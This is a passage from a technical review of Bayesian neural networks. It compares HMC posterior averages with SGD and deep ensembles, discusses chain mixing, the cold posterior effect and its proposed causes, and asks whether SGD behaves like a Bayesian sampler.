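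The experiment took so much computation because its HMC trajectories were long. The prior had variance 1/5, or a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.447, and each iteration simulated motion for a time of $\pi\sigma/2$. If the data do not constrain a weight, its posterior is the same as its prior, and the weight oscillates with a period of $2\pi\sigma$. After a quarter of that period, its position depends only on the random momentum it started with, so the new draw is independent of the old one. With a step size of 0.00001, a quarter period takes about 70,000 leapfrog steps, each requiring a pass through the data. Three chains with 240 retained draws each therefore needed about 51 million passes. Including the discarded early part of each chain, the total is above 60 million, compared with 200 for Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network.

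At $T=1$ the HMC average had higher accuracy and test log-likelihood than either a single SGD network or a deep ensemble of 50 networks. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images and average accuracy across corrupted versions of them.

| Method | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC average | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

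The HMC figures appear to be means over separate chains, so averaging the predictions from all 720 draws may give slightly better results. On the ordinary images, HMC made about 115 fewer mistakes than the deep ensemble. Even if the two methods had no mistakes in common, the standard error of that difference would be about 47, so sampling error in the test images is unlikely to explain it.

Most of HMC's lead over the single network also comes from averaging. The deep ensemble gained 5.1 points over one SGD network and HMC gained 6.2, so averaging optimised networks gives about four-fifths of the improvement. The remaining 1.1 points are the best evidence yet that averaging posterior samples can work better than averaging optimised networks, though HMC had more networks to average and used far more computation. Izmailov and colleagues also tuned the prior separately for each method, which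 is fair to each but means that the methods differed in their priors as well as in the noise.

The posterior averages in the two papers have similar accuracy, 88.2% for Wenzel and colleagues and 89.6% for Izmailov and colleagues. The ranking reverses mainly because the SGD baselines differ by almost nine points, 92.2% against 83.4%. Wenzel and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images with random flips and crops, which help an SGD network a great deal and, as the next section explains, also affect the best temperature. Izmailov and colleagues' result therefore supports posterior averaging under matched conditions without augmentation. It doesn't show that HMC beats an ordinary, well-trained network, since a single SGD network trained with augmentation did better than their HMC average.

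### Why the posterior average fails on corrupted images

On the corrupted images, HMC lost its advantage and fell six points behind the deep ensemble. The worst case was strong pixelation, where HMC reached 44% accuracy and a single optimised network reached 69%.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of this failure to weights that the training data do not constrain. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are zero (black) in every image, so the weights attached to them affect neither the predictions nor the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for each such weight is the same as its prior. An optimiser with weight decay instead shrinks these weights to zero.

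The problem appears only when a test image has bright corners. Suppose 100 corner pixels take the value 0.5 and the prior variance is 1/5. In a posterior draw, these pixels add a random amount with variance $100\times0.5^2\times0.2=5$ (a standard deviation of about 2.2) to the input of each first-layer unit, whereas in the MAP network they add nothing. Averaging predictions over draws does not cancel this noise, because it passes through each draw's nonlinear layers first. In a model that is linear in its parameters, the noise would cancel and the average prediction would match the MAP estimate's.

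The argument extends from black pixels to any linear combination of the inputs that is constant throughout the training set. The posterior along the corresponding direction in the first layer's weights equals the prior. For convolutional layers, the same holds for combinations of pixels within the small patches that the filters cover. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on MNIST by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The MAP network was almost unaffected, while the posterior average degraded badly. When they added the noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

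The failures on smaller networks also fit this explanation. Added noise, which breaks linear relations between pixels, hurt the posterior average most. The posterior average stayed competitive when images were rotated, scaled or shifted, which tends to preserve those relations. With a heavier-tailed Laplace prior, a convolutional network's posterior average was no better than guessing on MNIST digits with added fog or altered brightness, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the posterior averages were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than both the MAP network and the ensemble.

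This result doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which holds for every test input, including corrupted ones, but assumes that the prior is right. An independent Gaussian prior gives a corner pixel as much potential influence on the label as a pixel in the middle. If that were true, a digit with bright corners would be hard to classify, and uncertainty would be the correct response. The prior leaves out something people know, which is that stray marks in the corner rarely change a digit.

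Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed the EmpCov prior, which gives the first layer's weights the covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the sampled weights stay near zero, much as the MAP weights do. With this prior, the posterior average became competitive with deep ensembles on a fully connected MNIST network and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The average still did worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the prior helped a convolutional MNIST network only a little unless it was changed further.

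Cooling the posterior tests this explanation. Tempering the whole posterior at $T=0.01$ reduces an unconstrained weight's variance to a hundredth of its prior value, which shrinks the disturbance in the example from 2.2 to 0.22. If such weights were the whole problem, cooling to that temperature should largely solve it. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, cooling helped against some kinds of noise, but it worsened performance under other corruptions and brought little improvement overall. Unconstrained first-layer weights are therefore probably an important cause but not the only one. Izmailov and colleagues note that a similar problem can arise deeper in the network, at units that output zero on all the training data.

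The optimiser's robustness also depends on weight decay. Without it, weights that receive no gradient stay at their random starting values. Deep ensembles share this robustness because each member approximates a MAP estimate.

### Whether the HMC chains had mixed

All this assumes that the HMC draws represent the posterior. To test that, Izmailov and colleagues used a statistic called $\hat R$, which compares several chains. Take some quantity, such as one weight or the probability that the network gives one label for one test image. Let $W$ be its average variance within the separate chains and $V$ an estimate of its variance when the chains are pooled. Then

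$$\hat R=\frac{V}{W},$$

although many authors report the square root. If every chain explores the same distribution, $\hat R$ is close to 1. If the chains sit in different places, their means differ and $\hat R$ rises.

About 91% of the $\hat R$ values for predicted test-set probabilities were below 1.1 on CIFAR-10, and 98% were on IMDB. $\hat R$ was also near 1 for most individual weights, but very large for some. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that "the chains do not mix perfectly in the weight space".

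The threshold of 1.1 is lenient. If a predicted probability varies within each chain with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chain means can differ with a standard deviation of almost 0.1 and still pass. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, cite newer advice to run at least four chains and require a value below 1.01. Users of Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, made the same point about the threshold in the forum discussion *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*. One of them was still surprised by how well the chains had mixed, having expected each to stay in one of very many separate modes.

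Those modes come from symmetry. A layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 orderings that all give the same function, and with some activation functions, flipping the signs of a unit's weights also leaves the function unchanged. Papamarkou and colleagues show two chains in which the same weight settled near 8 in one and near −8 in the other. If the weight has a variance of about 1 within each chain, its $\hat R$ exceeds 100, but networks that differ only by such sign flips make identical predictions. A weight can therefore have a large $\hat R$ even when the predictions are sampled perfectly.

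A small $\hat R$ for a weight isn't very informative either. The network has several times more weights than there are training images, so many weights may be almost free to follow the prior. Those weights will look alike in every chain, even if the chains are in different regions of the posterior. This may be why most of the weights passed the $\hat R$ check.

Papamarkou and colleagues also tested how well unconverged chains predict. They ran ten HMC chains of 110,000 iterations each on networks with only 9 to 29 parameters. On data about penguins and hawks, $\hat R$ for the parameters was 1.61 and 1.44, far from convergence, but the average accuracies were 100% and 98%. HMC did worse on a noisy version of the exclusive-or function, in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its $\hat R$ was 13.9 and its accuracy was 74.8%, while a method that swaps states among ten chains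 reached 87.6%.

An unconverged chain can predict very well, but it can also lose 13 points on a problem with nine parameters. In the bad case, two of the HMC chains each learned about half of the input space and remained uncertain about the other half. These chains would probably have failed an $\hat R$ test on their predictions. This supports Izmailov and colleagues' choice to look at predictions first, and their own chains mostly passed that test.

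### Bushnaq's objection

Lucius Bushnaq disputes that choice in a forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. He argues that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so chains must mix in weight space, and that agreement between their predictions does not guarantee this. He suspects that the chains jump rapidly between basins and spend too little time in the large ones. In his view, simple functions occupy far more of weight space than complicated ones, so the undersampled basins would be the ones that generalise best.

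The HMC averages generalised better than networks trained with SGD on ordinary test data, and worse only when the test data came from a different distribution from the training data. Bushnaq's post mistakenly says that they generalised worse, and sets out to explain why. His theory predicts that SGD should do no better than Bayesian updating, so the main result agrees with it.

The mechanism he proposes also conflicts with how HMC works. Once the draws follow the posterior, HMC's accept-or-reject step makes moves from basin A to basin B exactly as frequent as moves from B to A. If A holds 1,000 times as much probability as B, a chain in B must be 1,000 times as likely to cross to A as a chain in A is to cross to B. A chain that jumped rapidly between the basins would be mixing well, and it would spend nearly all its time in A, as it should.

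Slow jumping would be a problem. If a chain in B had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding A at each iteration, it would have only about a 3% chance of finding A in the roughly 290 iterations that each HMC chain ran. All three chains could miss A, and $\hat R$ would still be close to 1 if they ended up in basins that make similar predictions. The symmetry argument explains why a failed test on the weights can be harmless, but it doesn't establish that the chains visited every important kind of function in the right proportion.

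No one has proved that the chains cover the posterior. $\hat R$ can detect disagreement between chains, but not a region that all of them have missed. A more direct test would be to start some chains in basins with a low estimated learning coefficient $\lambda$, which have unusually large volume for their loss, and check whether chains started elsewhere eventually make the same predictions.

Correct sampling would increase HMC's lead over SGD on ordinary test images if Bushnaq is right about which basins the chains missed. If the missed basins generalise worse, the exact posterior would perform below the published average. But better mixing would not fix the weakness Izmailov and colleagues found on corrupted images, because their result about unconstrained weights applies to the exact posterior.

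## Data augmentation, labels, priors and the cold posterior effect

A perfect sampler at $T=1$ can still predict worse than a colder one, because its predictions are only as good as the prior and likelihood that define its target. Wenzel et al. and Izmailov et al. sampled similar networks on CIFAR-10 but disagreed about whether $T=1$ is best. The most important difference between their experiments was data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image.

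### Turning augmentation off

Izmailov and colleagues ran the sampling code from Wenzel and colleagues with and without data augmentation. They also replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation. Each row of the table comes from averaging the draws of one chain.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=0.1$ |
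|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowered it by two to three points without. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

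Augmentation helps optimisers a great deal, but the table also shows that the Bayesian posterior ($T=1$) gained very little from it. With batch normalisation, augmentation added only half a point of accuracy at $T=1$, but almost six points at $T=0.1$.

Batch normalisation was also a plausible cause of the cold posterior effect, because it makes the output for one image depend on the others in its minibatch, so the likelihood no longer has a separate factor for each image. Replacing it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.4 points but did not change which temperature was better.

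Wenzel and colleagues had removed augmentation and batch normalisation together and still reported a faint cold posterior effect. Accuracy was 87.8% at $T=0.019$ and 87.1% at $T=1$, while cross-entropy was 0.39 at both. The accuracy gain is about three standard errors, but it is exaggerated because 0.019 was the best of several temperatures. They argued that augmentation could not fully explain the effect because their film-review network showed it without augmentation. Later results from Izmailov and colleagues weaken that argument. They ran the same code on the reviews with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, well above the 81% that they cite from Wenzel and colleagues' paper. With HMC, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the six temperatures they tried, from 0.03 to 10.

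### How much evidence a flipped copy carries

Wenzel and colleagues' sampler used a newly augmented copy of every image in each of its 1,500 epochs, but its likelihood was still scaled to 50,000 images. If the augmented copies add information, this likelihood gives the data too little weight, and a temperature below 1 restores some of it. Counting every copy as a new image would give the data too much weight, because copies of one photograph resemble each other and share a single label.

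Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out the right weight for a simple case. The task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ from observations that have each been copied $B$ times, with independent noise of variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ added to every copy. Two copies of one observation then have correlation

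$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\eta^2}.$$

Treating all the copies as independent gives the correct posterior only if one tempers the likelihood at

$$T^*=\frac{\sigma_\eta^2+B\sigma^2}{\sigma_\eta^2+\sigma^2}=1+(B-1)\rho .$$

This temperature is above 1, but it can still correspond to a cold posterior, because Bachmann and colleagues count $Bn$ data points where the usual code counts $n$. The equivalent temperature in the usual code is $T^*/B$, which is close to $\rho$ when $B$ is large. It is 0.106 with $\rho=0.1$ and 150 copies. With $\rho=1$ the copies are redundant and $T=1$ is correct in the usual code.

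For regression, Bachmann and colleagues derive a similar correlation between the errors on two copies, replacing $\sigma_\eta^2$ with the variance of the true model's output across copies and $\sigma^2$ with the noise in the labels. The best temperature is therefore lower when the model's output changes if the image is flipped, or when the labels have little noise.

In the Gaussian example, cooling helps because the model treats noisy copies of an observation as independent, with variance $\sigma^2+\sigma_\eta^2$, and so gives each observation too little weight. This does not show that augmentation adds data, since noisy copies cannot contain more information about the mean than the observation itself. A flipped photograph does give the network new information, because it shows that flipping leaves the label unchanged. Noci and colleagues point out that one could equally put this knowledge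 in the prior.

Bachmann and colleagues tested the prediction about invariance using group convolutions, which are layers with built-in insensitivity to flips and quarter turns. They compared an ordinary ResNet-20 with a version that used these layers and had about as many weights. With flips and crops as augmentation, the two networks had similar best temperatures. Adding quarter turns considerably lowered the ordinary network's best temperature but left the group-convolution network's almost unchanged. They then built a network that was almost exactly invariant to its augmentations, and $T=1$ in the usual counting did nearly as well as the best temperature. Adding a random rotation of 10 degrees, to which that network was not invariant, made the cold posterior effect reappear.

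These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the theory. They establish the direction of the shift but not its size, since the formula for $T^*$ is exact only for the Gaussian mean.

### A valid likelihood for augmented images

A separate complaint about augmentation is that the usual procedure has no valid likelihood. Because each step uses one random copy of an image, the sampler in effect targets an objective that averages the label's log probability over copies. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one copy of an image, and 0.1 and 0.9 on another. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$ for each class. These sum to 0.6, but the probabilities of all possible labels must sum to 1.

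In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) fixed this by averaging before taking the logarithm. One version averages the probabilities, which gives 0.5 for each class in the example. The other averages the logits, the raw outputs that the network turns into probabilities. The two versions can give very different results. If one copy has logits of 10 and −10 and the other has −1 and 1, averaging the logits makes the first class almost certain, while averaging the probabilities gives it about 0.56.

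With unlimited random augmented copies, Nabarro and colleagues could compute only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, using eight copies per image. They also tested a set of eight augmentations fixed in advance, which makes the likelihood exact. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 and 300 draws, temperatures below 1 gave better predictions in every case except averaging logits over the fixed set, which was also clearly the worst model they tried. The best result came from averaging probabilities over unlimited copies at $T=0.001$.

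An invalid likelihood therefore does not cause the effect. Nabarro and colleagues reverse Izmailov and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that augmentation improves predictions so much that the right model surely includes it, so the absence of the effect without augmentation is the artefact. They suspect that the labels or the prior cause the effect. They also reject the idea that augmented copies add data, because a person labelled only the original image, and an unlimited supply of copies would outweigh any prior.

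Bachmann and colleagues reply that the repaired model treats the copies as hidden causes of the observed image, whereas in practice the copies are made from the image. They argue that correlation between the copies limits how much evidence they add, so even infinitely many do not overwhelm the prior. How much one label should count when it applies to many copies remains in dispute. Nabarro and colleagues' likelihood sums to 1, but it still gives each image one label's worth of evidence, so their experiment does not show that this is the right amount.

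Izmailov and colleagues used HMC only without data augmentation, so no HMC run settles the question. All the results with augmentation in this section come from SG-MCMC.

### Labels on which several people agreed

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, starts from how people assemble image benchmarks. The makers of CIFAR-10 told their labellers that wrongly including an image was worse than leaving one out, and ImageNet's makers required several labellers to agree. In Aitchison's simplified model, $S$ people label each image independently. If they all agree, the image enters the dataset with that label; otherwise it is discarded.

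Suppose two networks are equally probable beforehand, and for a certain photograph network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 while network B gives it 0.6. If one person labels the photograph "cat", the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of $0.9/0.6=1.5$. If three people independently label it "cat", the odds rise by a factor of $1.5^3\approx3.4$. If the dataset records only one of those three labels, the ordinary likelihood gives a factor of 1.5, and tempering the likelihood at $T=1/3$ cubes this factor to give the correct 3.4. Over ten such photographs, the odds in favour of A are about 58 to 1 with one label each and about 192,000 to 1 with three.

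The discarded images are also evidence. Three labellers disagree on such a photograph with probability $1-0.9^3-0.1^3=0.27$ under A and 0.72 under B, so each rejection favours B by a factor of about 2.7. A cold posterior leaves out this evidence, so it only approximates the correct posterior under Aitchison's model.

Wenzel and colleagues showed that label probabilities raised to the power $1/T$ sum to less than 1, and that one can repair this by adding an extra outcome to absorb the remainder. They called the repair non-Bayesian because the extra outcome could never happen. In Aitchison's model, it happens whenever labellers disagree and the image is rejected.

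Aitchison tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy. One dataset contained randomly chosen galaxies, and a second, curated dataset contained the galaxies on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the test error and the test log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the curated dataset, but by only about 20% on the random one.

Another test used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Aitchison trained on those images and tested on the usual training set. The cold posterior effect was strong with one label per image and nearly vanished with all 50. Aitchison admits that this result was hard to avoid, because using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which already has most of the effect of cooling. In a third test, adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels weakened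 the cold posterior effect and, with enough errors, reversed it. Aitchison reads this as evidence against the prior as the cause. But a sharper posterior fits wrong labels more closely, so almost any explanation would predict some weakening.

Noci and colleagues raise the most serious difficulty for the curation explanation. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated, yet neither shows the cold posterior effect without augmentation. To test whether curation could cause the effect at all, they trained a network to act as the labellers, drew several labels per image from its predicted probabilities, and discarded images whose labels differed. The effect appeared when they curated both the training and test sets, but not when they curated only the training set.

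This matches Aitchison's results on artificial data, where the best temperature stayed near 1 as long as the test score included the ambiguous inputs. Low temperatures seem to do better on curated data largely because curation removes the hard cases on which a confident network would score badly. A posterior average that looks underconfident on a benchmark might have about the right confidence on unfiltered images.

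*On uncertainty, tempering, and data augmentation in Bayesian classification* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) also attributes the cold posterior effect to the likelihood. Noci and colleagues recount a result by Adlam and colleagues (2020) for Gaussian process regression, where the posterior can be calculated exactly. Cooling still helps there if the model assumes more noise than the data contain, so a cold posterior effect can occur without imperfect sampling.

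### Priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect, because networks with weights drawn from a unit Gaussian gave nearly every image the same few labels. They tried to fix this with He scaling, which sets the variance of a layer's weights to 2 divided by the number of inputs to each unit. Networks drawn this way still favoured the same classes for every image, even with the bias terms also held close to zero. The effect remained under He scaling, and overall performance fell. In fully connected networks, the best temperature was lower with more layers or units, as one would expect if an unsuitable prior does more harm in larger networks.

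Izmailov and colleagues found the prior much less important. Without augmentation, HMC at $T=1$ beat SGD at every prior variance they tested on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, although very small variances hurt HMC's performance. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so these results give little reason to prefer any of the three.

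A prior matters most when data are scarce, so Noci and colleagues tested its role by sampling ResNet-20 posteriors on random subsets of SVHN, without augmentation and with the same number of gradient steps. The full dataset had shown no cold posterior effect, but subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images did, and the effect was stronger in the smaller ones. Curation cannot easily explain this, because a random subset is as curated as the full dataset.

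They saw the same trend on a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points, where the best boundary between the classes is a straight line. With 32 points, the posterior at $T=1$ gave a more complicated boundary than the one at $T=0.01$. A network with one hidden layer can represent the straight line, but the prior gave too much probability to complicated functions. By contrast, $T=1$ was best in Wenzel and colleagues' earlier experiment, where the labels were generated by networks drawn from the prior.

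Better priors do not reliably remove the effect, however. According to Noci and colleagues, *Bayesian neural network priors revisited* (Fortuin et al., 2021) found that heavy-tailed priors improved fully connected networks and reduced their need for cooling. Heavy-tailed priors also removed the effect in convolutional networks, but with smaller gains in performance. Priors that correlate neighbouring weights in a convolutional filter improved performance but, according to Nabarro and colleagues, made the effect larger in a ResNet on CIFAR-10. A prior can evidently improve predictions at every temperature but help most at low temperatures, so the size of the effect is a poor measure of a prior's quality.

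The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning. *Priors Matter* (2025) trained agents to play simple video games by Bayesian Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, and found that lower temperatures went with higher scores over 50 runs. These agents learn from rewards, so curated human labels cannot explain the result.

### Underfitting

The causes above can all make the posterior at $T=1$ underfit the training data, whether because the likelihood gives the data too little weight or because the prior favours the wrong functions. By Zhang's theorem, misspecification produces the cold posterior effect only when the posterior underfits, and a short calculation shows why this is plausible.

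Let only the likelihood be tempered, and write $\hat L$ for a draw's training loss and $L$ for its expected test loss. Then

$$\frac{d}{d(1/T)}\,\mathbb{E}[L]=-\,n\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat L,L),$$

where the average and the covariance are over draws at temperature $T$. Cooling improves the average draw whenever draws that fit the training data better also tend to predict test data better. Cooling never raises the draws' average training loss, so if it lowers their test loss too, the posterior at $T=1$ was worse on both, which is what underfitting means.

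Zhang uses the covariance to explain the role of augmentation without deciding whether the augmented likelihood is valid. Augmentation strengthens the cold posterior effect on single draws if it makes the training loss a better guide to the expected test loss. Zhang gives similar conditions for the posterior average. The average needs its own conditions because cooling also makes the draws more alike. This reduces the gain from averaging, so the average can get worse even when every draw improves.

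Underfitting does not explain what causes the effect, but it suggests an easy check. If cooling lowers the training loss but not the test loss of the averaged prediction, a stronger likelihood is unlikely to help.

### When the approximation needs cooling

Many Bayesian methods replace the posterior with something simpler instead of sampling it, and this can itself create a cold posterior effect. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven such methods at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors. They left out augmentation so that it could not confound the results, and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for every combination.

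The method strongly affected both accuracy and the effect of temperature, but the prior family made little difference to either. Three of the methods fit a Gaussian to the posterior. Two of these, Bayes by Backprop and the newer IVON, are mean-field methods, which treat every weight as independent. Both needed strong cooling, and even at their best temperatures they had the lowest accuracy of all the methods. The third, the Laplace approximation, centres a Gaussian on the MAP estimate and was only slightly more accurate. It had a good log-likelihood but poor calibration, and its response to temperature varied.

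The other four methods train a group of networks together and push their weights or predictions apart. These methods often matched or exceeded the accuracy of the single SGD network, and they depended much less on temperature. Part of their advantage presumably comes from averaging several separately placed networks, as a deep ensemble does. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the method first, then tuning the temperature, then trying other simple priors.

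That advice applies to the methods they tested, which did not include HMC or SG-MCMC. They also kept each prior's scale fixed, so the result is about the prior's shape, not its width. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the mean-field methods needed a lot of cooling, whereas Izmailov and colleagues and Noci and colleagues found that SG-MCMC needed none. Approximation error is the most likely reason for the difference.

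Odgers and colleagues offer a mechanism in *Gaussian mean field variational inference can overestimate predictive variance* (2026). According to Cheng and colleagues, the paper shows that mean-field methods can underestimate the variance of the weights while overestimating the variance of the predictions, and that cooling partly corrects the overestimate.

An example with two weights shows how both can happen. Each weight has a posterior variance of 1, their correlation is −0.9, and the prediction depends on their sum. The true variance of the sum is $1+1-1.8=0.2$. The best-fitting Gaussian with independent weights gives each weight a variance of $1-0.9^2=0.19$, which is far too small, but gives their sum a variance of 0.38, almost twice the true value. Lowering the temperature to 0.53 corrects the variance of the sum but moves the variance of each weight even further below 1. The overestimate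 can be much larger when many weights share a constraint.

A cold posterior effect in a mean-field method is therefore weak evidence about the exact posterior. The effect may arise only because the approximation spreads its predictions too widely.

### Fixing the temperature or tuning it

A comparison that holds $T$ at 1 tests whether the posterior defined by a particular prior and likelihood predicts better than an optimiser. If the posterior loses, any of the causes above could be responsible, and the result is weak evidence about other priors or likelihoods. A comparison that tunes $T$ tests the broader claim that sampling at some temperature in the range beats the optimiser. The range usually includes temperatures so low that a win may come only from averaging the saved networks. A win is evidence that the noise helps only if the chosen temperature also beats $T=0$ under the same procedure,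 with the same number of saved networks.

The choice of tempering scheme also matters for the optimiser. Aitchison found a very strong cold posterior effect in MAP estimation, which has no sampling noise, using a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation and tempering only the likelihood. Lowering the temperature in this scheme amounts to reducing weight decay, so a study that tunes the temperature for the sampler but leaves the optimiser's weight decay fixed has tuned regularisation only for the sampler.

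Augmentation raises a similar problem. Switching it off for both methods tends to favour the sampler, because an SGD network normally depends on it heavily, whereas Izmailov and colleagues' sampler lost about one point of accuracy or less without it at $T=1$. Keeping it on with $T$ fixed at 1 puts the sampler at a disadvantage, because the usual likelihood leaves most of the benefit unused. Reporting results with and without augmentation, both at $T=1$ and at a temperature chosen on validation data, would distinguish a failure of the Bayesian posterior from a failure of the whole sampling procedure.

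## Whether optimisers already find the functions the posterior favours

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) examined whether an optimiser and a posterior sampler arrive at the same kind of network, which test scores alone cannot show. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, they counted how often training arrives at each possible function and compared the counts with the functions' posterior probabilities. If the two match, ordinary training is already close to drawing from the posterior.

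### Counting functions

Many settings of the weights give the same function, so the comparison has to be between functions. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by the labels it gives a small test set. They turned each dataset into a two-class problem, such as odd against even digits, so 100 test images allow $2^{100}$ functions, or about $10^{30}$. They trained a network from random starting weights until the first epoch in which it classified every training example correctly, then recorded the labels it gave the test images. They usually repeated this between 10,000 and a million times. The fraction of runs that produced a given function estimates the probability that the optimiser finds it.

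The posterior probability of a function $f$ given the training set $S$ is

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)} .$$

Here $P(S)$ is the probability that random weights give all the correct training labels, and $P(f)$ is the probability that they give both those labels and $f$'s test labels. The likelihood is 1 for a network that fits every training label and 0 for any other. This posterior is therefore closer to a very cold posterior than to the $T=1$ posterior of the HMC experiments, whose draws may misclassify training images.

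Almost no random network fits 10,000 labels, so Mingard and colleagues could not estimate these probabilities by sampling random networks and counting those that fit. They used a Gaussian process instead. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances determined by the architecture. With squared-error loss, one can sample the posterior exactly and use the sign of each output as its label. Cross-entropy loss needs a further approximation, expectation propagation.

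### How closely the counts match

The main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images with squared-error loss. A million SGD runs and a million Gaussian-process draws had 913 functions in common, which 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws produced. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and the two methods' probabilities for a common function typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

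The same experiments compare the average error of a single posterior draw with that of a single optimised network, a comparison most sampling studies do not report. All rows below use squared-error loss.

| Data and network | Test examples | Optimiser | Optimised network | Gaussian-process draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 100 | SGD | 2.01% | 2.00% |
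| IMDB reviews, LSTM | 50 | Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% |
| Ionosphere (radar data), fully connected | 50 | Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50 | SGD | 2.64% | 3.22% |
| The same, 20% of training labels randomised | 50 | SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% |

With clean labels, neither method has a consistent advantage. With randomised labels, the posterior draw generalises much better, and the two methods no longer find mostly the same functions. SGD still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but three-quarters of its runs ended at functions that the Gaussian process never produced. Mingard and colleagues explain that wrong labels make the posterior less concentrated, so other influences on the optimiser matter more. Both methods had to fit the wrong labels here, but in practice people would normally stop SGD before it memorised them, which could narrow the gap.

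Changing the optimiser affected the error rate more than the main result suggests. The next table gives results for the fully connected network on MNIST, trained with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128.

| Optimiser | Stopped at zero training error | After 64 more epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

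Adam's error fell to 1.13% with batches of 32 and rose to 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error with batches of 512 to 2.14%. Adam with batches of 32 also found much the same functions as RMSprop with batches of 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches generalised better instead. In every case, the probability that the optimiser found a function still correlated strongly with that function's posterior probability.

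### The argument for the architecture

The idea has an earlier test in Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and so $2^{128}$ possible functions. When they drew the weights at random, some functions appeared vastly more often than others, and all the common ones had short descriptions. A result from algorithmic information theory predicts this pattern:

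$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. If $a=1$, making the description 20 bits longer lowers the ceiling on the probability by a factor of a million.

Valle Pérez and colleagues then trained the network on 118 of the 128 inputs. Plain SGD often failed to fit them, so they used Adam and a variant of SGD that more often samples examples the network has recently got wrong. The frequencies of the resulting functions, averaged over training sets, were close to the Gaussian-process probabilities, with some scatter. The agreement was significantly worse when they lowered the prior's scale parameters from 10 to 1. This weakens the result, because the optimiser doesn't determine which scale is right for the comparison.

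Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture supplies most of the bias towards functions that generalise, and that the optimiser makes second-order adjustments. They reason that posterior probabilities vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data, so an optimiser that favours some functions by a factor of ten cannot overcome the differences. If so, the volume of weights that produce a function, which the learning coefficient describes near a minimum, would largely determine where training ends.

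### What the agreement can hide

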